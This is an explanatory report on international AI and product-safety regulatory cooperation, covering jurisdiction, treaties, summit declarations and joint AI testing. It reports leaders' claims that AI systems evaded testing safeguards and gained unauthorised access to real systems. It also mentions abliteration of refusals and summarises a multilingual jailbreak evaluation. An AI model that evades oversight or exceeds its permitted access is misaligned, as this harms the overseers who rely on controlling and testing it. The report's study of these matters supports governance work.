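# International cooperation on technology safety regulation and how a national regulator could support it

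## Why does technology safety regulation need cooperation between countries?

International cooperation on technology safety regulation means governments and their agencies working together on rules for products such as toys, medicines and artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and on enforcing them. They need to cooperate because companies sell across borders, and a product from one country can injure people in dozens of others. The safety agency in each of those countries can search premises, seize goods and collect fines only on its own territory.

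A *home regulator* is the regulator of the country where a product's developer is based. A *host regulator* is the regulator of any other country where people use the product or where it does harm. One agency can play both roles. For example, an American agency is the home regulator of an American toy maker and the host regulator of a Chinese one.

### What a safety regulator does

A safety regulator is a public body with legal powers over products. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which Congress created in 1972, is a typical example. In *The Consumer Product Safety Act*, the Congressional Research Service describes the agency's work as a mix of monitoring, research, investigation, standard-setting and enforcement. The CPSC says its founding statute allows it to develop mandatory standards, pursue recalls and, in some circumstances, ban a product. Under the U.S. Code, a company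 breaks the law if it refuses inspectors entry, withholds a required report or ignores an order to repair, replace or refund. Most cases end in milder action. In the notice *SHEIN Distribution Corporation Recalls Baby Rattle and Teether Toy Sets*, the agency told parents to stop using toys that broke a mandatory ban on small parts and to claim a refund from the seller. Some regulators also license products. A medicines agency, for example, must approve a drug before anyone may sell it.

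A regulator can force an unwilling company to disclose its files, unlike several other bodies that are easily confused with it. An AI safety institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, tests and studies advanced AI for a government, usually without the power to order companies to do anything. A standards body writes technical specifications, which are voluntary unless a government writes them into law. A diplomatic forum, such as the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, brings ministers together to agree on declarations and joint projects. A regulator may use the work of all these bodies.

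### Why enforcement stops at the border

Lawyers call a state's authority its *jurisdiction* and divide it into three kinds, each of which international law limits differently. In *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, Ryngaert (2021) takes the definitions from the Restatement (Fourth) of Foreign Relations Law (2018), an influential American summary of the law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law, mainly through courts and tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel people to comply.

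A state may regulate conduct abroad if it has a "genuine connection" to that conduct. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists six traditional grounds for such a connection, including the nationality of the person who acts and, more useful to a safety regulator, a substantial effect inside the country. Many states rely on that second ground to apply their competition laws to foreign companies whose conduct harms competition in domestic markets. A government can also attach conditions to its own market. Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law* gives the example of the European Union's data protection rules, which American technology companies must follow to gain access to European customers. Since several states can have a genuine connection to the same conduct, and customary international law has no rule for ranking their claims, a chatbot sold in a hundred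 countries may have to comply with the rules of every one of them.

States have less freedom to enforce their laws abroad than to extend them there. The classic authority is the *Lotus* case of 1927, which arose after a French steamer collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas and Turkey prosecuted a French officer. The Permanent Court of International Justice sided with Turkey and gave states wide freedom to extend the reach of their laws and courts. But it also held that a state "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless custom or a treaty permits it. Later practice has narrowed the freedom by requiring a genuine connection, but the prohibition still stands. Ryngaert's examples of enforcement are arresting a fugitive, seizing evidence and inspecting facilities. The distinction is fairly intuitive, because two countries' rules can apply to one factory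 without either government displacing the other, whereas a foreign inspector who forces the factory door takes over a function that the local state reserves for itself.

This line is harder to draw for digital evidence. Police officers plainly cannot fly abroad and seize a server. But Ryngaert finds that a growing number of mostly Western states order companies within their reach to hand over data from servers abroad, or plan to, and that the legality of such orders remains unsettled.

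Courts fall somewhere in between. In *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law*, Dodge, Roberts and Stephan (2018) defend the position they took as reporters for the Restatement, that customary international law sets no limit on a court's authority over foreign defendants apart from immunities, such as those of foreign states. They point out that governments do not protest when a foreign court claims too much authority, but decline to enforce its judgment. Ryngaert suspects that the genuine-connection requirement applies to courts as well. This dispute matters less to a regulator than what both sides accept, which is that a court may well rule against an absent foreign company, but the ruling has force abroad only if another state chooses to enforce it.

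In March 2026, the CPSC warned the public to stop using a full-face snorkel mask that could make breathing difficult. Amazon customers had bought about 84,000 of them over almost seven years, and the Chinese seller had not responded to the agency, according to the trade newsletter Product Safety Letter. American safety law covered the masks, but nobody within the agency's reach would carry out a recall. American sellers sometimes refuse too. On the same day, the agency issued a similar warning about chests of drawers from a company in Denver, but it can still take that company to an American court.

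### The problems that cross borders

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that companies often deploy AI systems far from where they built them, so the harm may fall on another country. The report, a scientific review that began with the governments at the Bletchley summit, names four difficulties that are harder to handle without strong coordination: harm that crosses borders, firms that relocate to escape strict rules, governments with very unequal capacity, and incompatible national standards.

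Spillover is fundamentally a problem of incentives. A national regulator answers to its own legislature, and its statute may give less protection to people abroad. The U.S. Code exempts consumer goods made and labelled for export from the product safety statute, unless they end up on sale in the United States or the CPSC finds that exporting them creates an unreasonable risk to US consumers. Congress has added some protection for importing countries. An exporter of goods that fail a US safety rule must tell the CPSC thirty days ahead, the CPSC must alert the importing government, and since 2008 it may block the shipment unless that government has agreed to accept it. But this procedure depends on there being a physical shipment, because the exporter must state its date, port and quantity. A company that offers an AI model over the internet has none of these to report.

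Most countries mainly use AI models developed elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues cite figures showing that developers in the United States produced 64.5% of the notable models of 2024, and Chinese developers 24.2%. A few of these models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education around the world, so a fault in one model can cause problems in many places at once. The governments of the countries where models are developed are best placed to intervene early. But they increasingly see AI as economically and strategically important, and they may hesitate to slow their own developers if they expect other countries not to do the same.

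A company could move its headquarters to avoid safety rules, but it would still have to meet the rules of every country where it sells. It could more easily escape supervision of practices that a regulator cannot see from outside, such as how it trains a model or guards it against theft.

Duplicated testing costs companies money and takes up the time of regulators' limited staff. In *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?* (2021), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, divides a trader's costs into finding out what each country requires, adapting production to it, and proving compliance to each administration. The best figure comes from chemicals, where countries in an OECD system accept safety data from one another's laboratories. The reduced testing, together with common tools and policies, saves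 more than €309 million a year. The OECD calls this a rare case in which anyone has quantified both the benefits and the costs. A much larger figure, about $780 billion a year for regulatory differences in finance, deserves less weight because it is based on financial institutions' perceptions of their costs.

Regulators also need cooperation to obtain evidence. More than half of all criminal investigations involve a request for electronic evidence across a border, according to a 2018 European Commission assessment cited by the OECD. AI investigations are likely to depend on such requests even more. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose during development and how a model performed in internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues note that much of this stays undisclosed. A host regulator may therefore have injured people in its country and a rule that applies to the case,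 while the documents and the engineers are in another country, where only the home regulator can compel anyone to produce them. The home regulator may have no complaint to act on and no breach of its own law. Cooperation is needed mainly because each regulator holds only part of what an effective investigation requires.

### What cooperation costs

Cooperation also has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues list limits on national sovereignty, the loss of regulatory experiments, and long negotiations among countries with different priorities and values. They add that governments lose some freedom to fit rules to their own culture, economy and institutions, and they leave open where the benefits of coordination outweigh these drawbacks. The OECD's list overlaps with theirs and also includes the staff and money needed to maintain an arrangement, and bottlenecks in implementing it. Some countries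 may also benefit without contributing their share.

If every country adopts the same safety rule early, regulators cannot compare it with a different one. This matters particularly in AI, where nobody yet knows which safety rules work best.

The OECD suggests that before committing to cooperating, governments ask whether the problem crosses borders, whether it is complex enough to require pooled expertise, and whether foreign parties hold critical elements of the regulator's task. For advanced AI, the answer to each is fairly clearly yes. But the OECD also singles out fields with settled science and shared methods, such as chemical testing, as natural candidates for cooperation, and AI fits that description poorly. Bengio and colleagues describe methods for measuring AI capabilities as immature, and benchmark scores as an unreliable guide to how a system behaves in use. That weakens the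 argument for a single detailed rulebook now, but not the argument for helping another regulator obtain documents, which requires no agreement on how to score a model.

### Forms of cooperation, from loosest to tightest

Cooperation ranges from a phone call between officials to a treaty. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, describes an OECD scheme with eleven categories; the table below uses seven.

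| Form | What the countries do | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Officials compare experience, with no duty to act on it | Consumer agencies discuss rogue online shops in the International Consumer Protection Enforcement Network. |
| Shared methods | Laboratories measure the same thing in the same way | Testers in different countries check an electric kettle against one international standard. |
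| Information exchange | Agencies pass on what they know about a product or hazard | Governments post outbreaks of animal disease to a shared online system, so that meat importers can react early. |
| Mutual recognition | A regulator accepts another country's tests, audits or approvals | A laboratory in the exporting country certifies a telephone against the importing country's rules, and nobody repeats the test. |
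| Enforcement cooperation | One regulator helps another with a particular case | The US and Canadian product safety agencies announce some recalls of children's goods jointly. |
| Common binding rules | Countries take on the same legal obligations | Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out the ozone-depleting coolants in household refrigerators. |
| International inspectorate | An international body checks compliance on the territory of states that have consented | Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit plants that make thiodiglycol, an ink solvent that can also serve to make mustard gas. |

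The order is approximate. The Open Data Institute notes that tighter forms of cooperation can reduce friction for companies more, but they become harder to reach as more countries join. Mutual recognition sits in the middle, and the OECD finds that it works only where countries already have similar rules and regulators trust each other's systems. Even so, the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation* (2013) identified a shift from complete harmonisation towards flexible arrangements such as mutual recognition.

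Governments rarely rely on one form of cooperation. In consumer protection, they combine binding agreements, non-binding memoranda between agencies, informal networks and staff exchanges. Countries with binding agreements still need the looser forms. European Union member states share a large body of product law, but national authorities enforce much of it, and the OECD reports that approaches to inspection and enforcement can differ significantly even under common rules. A treaty on AI safety would face the same problem, because without an international inspectorate each country's own agency would have to carry out inspections.

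## Which international bodies and agreements deal with AI safety, and what do they bind anyone to do?

Governments have signed about ten international texts on AI safety since 2023. Two are treaties, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The others are political declarations, voluntary codes and United Nations resolutions. None yet gives a regulator a working procedure for getting documents from a developer abroad, or for having the developer's home regulator act on its behalf. The European Union's AI Act binds companies, but regulators outside the EU cannot use it to demand help from European regulators.

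A treaty binds a state only after the state ratifies (formally accepts) it, usually with parliament's approval. Signing comes earlier and mainly obliges the state not to undermine the treaty in the meantime. A ratified treaty binds only governments, so it affects companies through the laws governments pass to carry it out. Political declarations and company pledges create no legal duty, although a consumer agency may be able to use its own law to treat a company's broken public promise as a deceptive practice.

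| Text and date | Who is in | Legal force | Role for regulators in each other's cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (opened for signature September 2024) | Signers include the US, the UK, the EU, Canada and Japan | Binds states that ratify | General duty to cooperate; no procedure for a particular case |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | 38 founding members, including China, Russia and Brazil | Treaty; China was the first to ratify | None among its stated aims |
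| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (August 2025) | Open to all UN members | No duties for states or companies | None |
| Summit declarations (Bletchley 2023, Seoul 2024, Paris 2025) | Between 27 and 58 countries | Political | None; the Seoul statement has safety institutes share testing methods |
| Seoul company commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies at first | Voluntary | None |
| G7 code of conduct (October 2023) and OECD reporting framework (February 2025) | Companies that volunteer | Voluntary | None; regulators can read the published answers |
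| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | Leaders of about 20 countries and the European Commission's president | Political | Asks governments to share reports of serious incidents |
| Paris Call (9 November 2026) | Nine countries and nine companies on the Dutch government's list | Political | Promises information sharing; a mechanism is only to be explored |

### The Council of Europe convention

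The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature, and countries outside Europe may join. The United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and the European Union were among the first ten signers, and Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in 2025. The convention takes effect about three months after five signers ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members. It binds only those that have ratified it, so a government that has only signed has not yet accepted the convention's legal duties.

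A state that ratifies must have procedures for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, it must require tests before anyone first uses a system and again after significant changes. It must give people a way to complain if a system seriously affects their rights, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. These duties are safety regulation of a kind, though they are aimed more at discrimination and surveillance than at models that help someone build a weapon.

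The convention's scope has large gaps. Its duties apply in full to public authorities and to companies working for them. For all other companies, each state chooses between applying the same duties and taking "other appropriate measures", so two countries can both comply while treating the same developer differently. States need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security, and it does not cover national defence. Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights. This exemption matters for frontier AI models, which are at or near the most capable of their time, because a developer may train and test one for months before release. Whether use by the developer's own staff makes a system "available" is open to argument.

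Each party must have an independent oversight body with adequate powers, and the parties must cooperate and exchange useful information about AI's effects on rights. They report to a conference of the parties and settle disputes by negotiation. None of this gives a regulator in Ottawa a right to files it needs from a company in London. But if both countries ratify, the regulator will have a British counterpart whose independence and powers the UK has promised to maintain, an assurance it can't count on elsewhere.

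### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found an intergovernmental organisation for AI, headquartered there. *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among the signatories. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian signatories. According to CCTV News's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), eight more countries joined at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

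By 9 November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first country to ratify the agreement, with its legislature's approval. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, gave these details at a press conference (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). He also said that China would keep working to get the organisation running, so it was evidently still in preparation.

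The agreement is a treaty, but its published aims are broad. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Xinhua lists the aims as promoting international cooperation and global governance, and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". Guo emphasised practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Most of the members use AI models built elsewhere, so their agencies are mainly host regulators, and many of them lack training and expertise.

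If a Chinese model caused harm in Tanzania, the organisation would at least give Tanzanian officials a place to raise it with the Chinese government, although nothing in the stated aims obliges China to respond. It would help less with an American model, because the United States has not joined. Some members also support initiatives from outside the organisation. Georgia has signed the Council of Europe convention, and Kazakhstan's president signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI, whose other signers are largely European.

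### The United Nations

The UN has the widest membership of any body that deals with AI but has so far created the fewest duties. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, traces the UN's steps on AI in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The Secretary-General set up an advisory body of experts, which published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in 2024. UN members then adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of shared aims for digital technology. In August 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution to establish the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

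The panel consists of forty experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. Its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. It published a preliminary report in July 2026, the same month that governments, companies and researchers met in Geneva for the Global Dialogue. Neither body can inspect a company, order a test or receive a complaint from a regulator. The panel could still help with enforcement indirectly, because two regulators that disagree about whether a capability is dangerous could refer to the same scientific account, written by people neither regulator employs.

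The Security Council is the only UN organ that could impose binding duties concerning AI on every member state. It met to discuss AI on 23 September 2026, but a meeting creates no obligations. A binding decision would require all five permanent members, which include the United States, China and Russia, to agree or abstain.

In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. He can propose the framework and convene the talks, but only member states can accept it.

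### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

The UK government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration set no rules or tests. The signatories recognised "substantial risks" from deliberate misuse and from loss of control over systems that behave in ways people don't intend. Computer Weekly quotes them as being particularly concerned about cyber security and biotechnology.

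A smaller group went further the next day. Out-Law News reported that ten countries and the EU had agreed with leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, that government agencies would test new models before and after release. China was not among the ten. The arrangement was voluntary, but it gave governments a reason to build their own laboratories. Several of these laboratories later joined the testing network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), in which government institutes work on common methods.

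At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, companies and governments made separate promises. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework stating what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This is the most demanding promise companies have made at any of the summits. Yet each company chooses its own threshold and judges for itself whether a model has crossed it, so a regulator has no common limit to check against.

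The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries and the EU as signers of the Seoul Ministerial Statement, including the United States and India but not China. The signers agreed that frontier AI could pose severe risks if it meaningfully helped non-state actors to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. They also tasked the new AI safety institutes with sharing good practice and evaluation data, and with working towards compatible testing guidelines. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* found that the statement lacked specificity, which is fair, since the ministers listed factors that might go into a risk assessment without choosing among them.

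At the Paris summit in February 2025, 58 signatories, including China, France and India, endorsed a declaration in favour of open, inclusive and ethical AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reports that their reasons differed. British officials objected that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could hold the industry back.

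India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, and its declaration was again voluntary. The summ names changed from "safety" at Bletchley to "action" in Paris and "impact" in New Delhi, reflecting a wider agenda in which safety competes for attention with access to AI and its benefits for development. After four summits, governments share a vocabulary for severe risks and have a network of institutes that can study them, but the summits have not given any regulator new powers or duties.

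### The G7 code and the OECD's reporting framework

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, started the Hiroshima process under Japan's presidency in 2023. That October it published a code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. The code lists eleven actions developers should take, such as testing for risks before release, watching for misuse afterwards, publishing what their systems can and cannot do, protecting model files against theft, and sharing information about incidents with one another and with governments.

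The G7 did not provide a way to check whether a company was following the code, so the OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025. Participating companies voluntarily answer a common set of questions about how they identify risks, test their systems and handle incidents, and the answers are public. This helps regulators in countries with no AI developers, because they can compare several companies' practices without having to ask them for information. But the companies decide how much detail to give, and the framework gives regulators no power to demand the documents behind an answer.

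### The September 2026 Call for Control

On 21 September 2026, shortly before the Security Council met on AI, a group of leaders published a statement. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and the first signers. The leaders wrote that capable AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real systems. They made one request each to companies, governments and UN members.

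The leaders asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access to assess the risks. The word "mandatory" is a little odd, because only someone with legal power can make testing mandatory in any lasting sense, and the leaders did not promise to pass laws requiring it.

The Call asked governments and regional organisations to develop and coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. It asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution. Sharing incident reports is the part of the Call closest to enforcement cooperation. A shared report could prompt a host regulator to open an investigation, but it would not provide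 the evidence needed to complete one.

The first list of signatories to the Call had the leaders or foreign ministers of twenty countries and Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission. Most of the countries are European, including Germany, Spain, the Netherlands and every Nordic country except Sweden, but the list also includes Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. No company signed, since the Call was a statement by political leaders. A day after the first list, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India were missing. The signatories therefore asked a great deal of developers whose home regulators are mostly in other countries.

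### The Paris Call of November 2026

Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France brought governments and companies together in a single declaration. About fifty people, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, joined the discussion in Paris and by video on 9 November. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text.

The published lists of signers differ. On the day of the call, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands), ten companies and four civil society groups, and noted that the list was open and changing. The Dutch list, published the next morning, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, making nine countries. It names nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere,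 Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia) and omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on the Canadian list. The wording also differs slightly. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch and French (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026) versions add verification.

The additions matter politically because France, Japan and the UK had stayed out of the September Call. But Germany, Spain and the European Commission, which signed in September, are missing from the Paris list. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the talks. Google, Meta and Zhipu.ai had accepted the Seoul commitments two years before, so the Paris text covers fewer of the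 leading developers than the Seoul commitments did.

#### What the companies promised

Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practices and arrangements. A company that already lets outsiders test its models could comply without changing anything, and one that does not could argue that its models are not risky enough to justify outside testing.

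The commitment on shutdown is firmer. Developers commit to build fail-safe mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down a model's operations within their control, including during training and internal use, a stage the Council of Europe convention largely leaves out. However, the commitment does not specify when developers must use these mechanisms. In Seoul, by contrast, companies agreed in principle that some level of risk would oblige them to stop.

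Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have less control over a model once they release it. Users can remove a model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, a technique known as abliteration. The signers "acknowledge the risk" of this and stress that open models also benefit research, but do not commit to any countermeasure.

#### What the governments promised

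Signers of every kind commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. This is probably the most useful sentence in the text for a national regulator, since it gives the main role to agencies with legal powers and accepts their oversight throughout a model's life. The word "recognised" also allows an agency to adopt another country's standard instead of writing its own. But a country gains nothing from this commitment if it has no such standards.

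The governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including harm that crosses borders. They commit to offering confidential channels through which employees and others can report serious risks without retaliation. All signers agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which might hold testing protocols and stress test results. These shared materials would spare a small agency some work, but the documents that matter most in an investigation are likely to be sensitive.

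The signers commit in general terms to share information about incidents and to set up early warning systems, but the detail is more cautious. They see value in classifying incidents the same way and in passing on timely information about serious cyber incidents and losses of control. They will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be". Signing therefore created no new channel for a regulator to report a dangerous fault.

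#### Does it lack teeth?

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said that it does, and Stanciuc's report points to the absence of shared risk limits. The text supports the criticism. The signers speak of "tangible and immediate results" but give no dates. They name no capability or level of risk that would require a developer to stop, and nobody is assigned to check whether signers keep their word.

In his account of the meeting, Macron stressed that the participants agreed action was necessary and that everyone made commitments on independent evaluation, sharing alerts after serious incidents, and developers' responsibility. The text's lack of common limits is reasonable, because a limit would have required agreement on how to measure a model's danger, which scientists have not reached, and a stricter draft might have led the companies to withdraw. The lack of deadlines is harder to defend, because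 the signers could have fixed a date for the repository or for a decision on the incident mechanism without settling any scientific question.

### The proposed international institution

The September Call contains the most ambitious idea in these texts. The leaders want UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross "capability thresholds". They did not specify who would govern or fund it, or whether it would have inspectors.

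International standard-setting and inspection both have precedents. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets safety standards for aircraft and airlines, which states then apply through their own laws. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, under agreements those states have accepted. An institution could also convene states when an AI model reaches a set threshold. Governments would agree in advance on a capability that worries them, such as carrying out a major cyber attack without human help, and on a test for it. Once a model passed the test, the institution would call a meeting for governments to decide together what to do.

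Such an alarm works only if somebody has enough access to the model to run the test and is obliged to report the result, even if the developer or its home government would rather keep it private. The test also has to measure the right thing. Bengio and colleagues found benchmark scores unreliable, so the alarm could sound for a harmless model or fail to sound for a dangerous one.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, finds that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. It recommends a treaty with a threshold based on computing power, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Developers above the threshold would face audits of their models, security and internal governance. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Computing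 power is easier to measure than danger, but it is a rough proxy because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount. Only national legislatures can give the institutes, which mostly advise and test, the authority over companies that the proposal requires.

Supporters of an international body argue that no country can manage AI's risks alone. The World Internet Conference, which favours a framework centred on the UN, argues that one country's rules struggle to constrain AI effectively, yet its effects reach every country. It cites a rise in documented AI incidents from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. Those figures come from an OECD monitor that relies on news reports, so part of the increase probably reflects growing press interest in AI. A stronger argument is that most governments cannot test a frontier model themselves, and a shared institution could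 give them results that do not depend on the goodwill of the developer or its home country.

In August 2026, staff of Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signers. The signers did not ask for a slowdown itself or endorse any particular institution, but their request weakens the claim that the industry as a whole regards international oversight as a threat.

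Vance's objection in Paris applies more strongly to an institution than to a declaration. A body that sets standards could set them too early or too strictly, and it would be harder to correct than a national law. Governments may also refuse to let foreigners examine systems they regard as strategic assets. A treaty takes years to negotiate, while developers release new models every few months.

The most serious difficulty is membership, because the United States and China are home to most leading developers and neither signed the September Call. An institution without them could still write standards and train officials in other countries, but it could not verify what happens inside the laboratories that concern its members most. Both countries belong to the IAEA, so rivalry need not keep them out of a common inspectorate. AI would be harder to inspect than nuclear material, however, because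 the material is hard to make and hide, while a copy of a model fits on a few disks.

Another risk is ending up with several half-built bodies. The Shanghai organisation already claims a role in global AI governance, the UN has its panel and dialogue, and UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham said in September 2026 that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. A new institution would have to take over some of this work or compete with it. The September signers seem to have recognised this problem, since they asked UN members to build on existing mechanisms first.

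Of the three functions, convening looks the most achievable. It needs a secretariat, a list of thresholds and a duty to report, and governments could begin with the few capabilities they already agree are dangerous, such as help with biological weapons. Verification would be much harder. An international institution would depend on national agencies, because its staff could enter a developer's premises or demand its records only with the consent of the state. If the developer resisted, a national regulator would have to compel it, and would need a law allowing it to do so for an international purpose.

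## How do national institutes test AI models together, and can one country rely on another's results?

Nine countries and the European Union belong to the testing network, whose institutes have run three joint tests of AI models. If one institute finds a dangerous flaw, regulators in other countries have good reason to investigate. But they cannot yet accept a foreign test in place of their own, because governments have not agreed on who is qualified to test, what access testers need, or which results should lead to action.

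### The testing network

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded the network in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have set up institutes since then, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, but none had joined by July 2026.

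Korea AISI, the South Korean institute, lists three early areas of work for the network: the risks of synthetic content, testing AI systems, and risk assessment for advanced AI. It also notes that the network had no settled leadership for months after the Paris summit of February 2025. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, dropped "safety" from the network's name and narrowed their focus to the science of measuring and evaluating AI. The UK became Network Coordinator, as the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced, and took charge of turning the members' discussions into written guidance.

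The United States and Britain have different priorities for the network. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. NIST says CAISI takes part in the network to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will keep advocating for US interests there. British officials put more weight on public trust, which they see as necessary for people to adopt AI. Neither government presents the network as a way to enforce rules.

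### The three joint exercises

| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot (November 2024) | Llama 3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks, one of them in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore |
| Multilingual (February 2025) | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Responses to harmful requests in ten languages, with a separate cybersecurity strand | Singapore, with reruns by Japan and Australia; the UK for cybersecurity |
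| Agents (July 2025) | Four unnamed models, one of them closed | Leaks and fraud in nine languages; 119 hacking challenges | Singapore for leaks and fraud, with variations by France and Korea; the UK, EU and Australia for cybersecurity |

According to NIST, the three institutes ran the pilot mainly to learn how to run a test jointly. They used two benchmarks even though they knew these were probably too easy to tell modern models apart. Their technical staff met every week to coordinate. According to Korea AISI, the main lesson was that institutes need to align their methods.

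### The multilingual exercise

In the second exercise, the institutes tested whether a model's safeguards against harmful requests hold in languages other than English, and whether another AI model can grade the answers reliably. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe the procedure in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The institutes translated 699 English prompts from three public datasets into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, although only part of the set was translated for some languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its instructions.

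Singapore's institute ran the prompts through both models using its own testing software, Moonshot. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and recorded whether it was a refusal. People at the institutes then graded the answers in the languages they knew, and their grades overrode the third model's wherever the two differed.

The institutes anonymised the two models as A and B. On average, human graders accepted 85.1% of model A's answers and 73.7% of model B's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, though all languages stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Jailbreaking was the weakest area, with at least one of the models giving an acceptable answer only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Surprisingly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in other languages.

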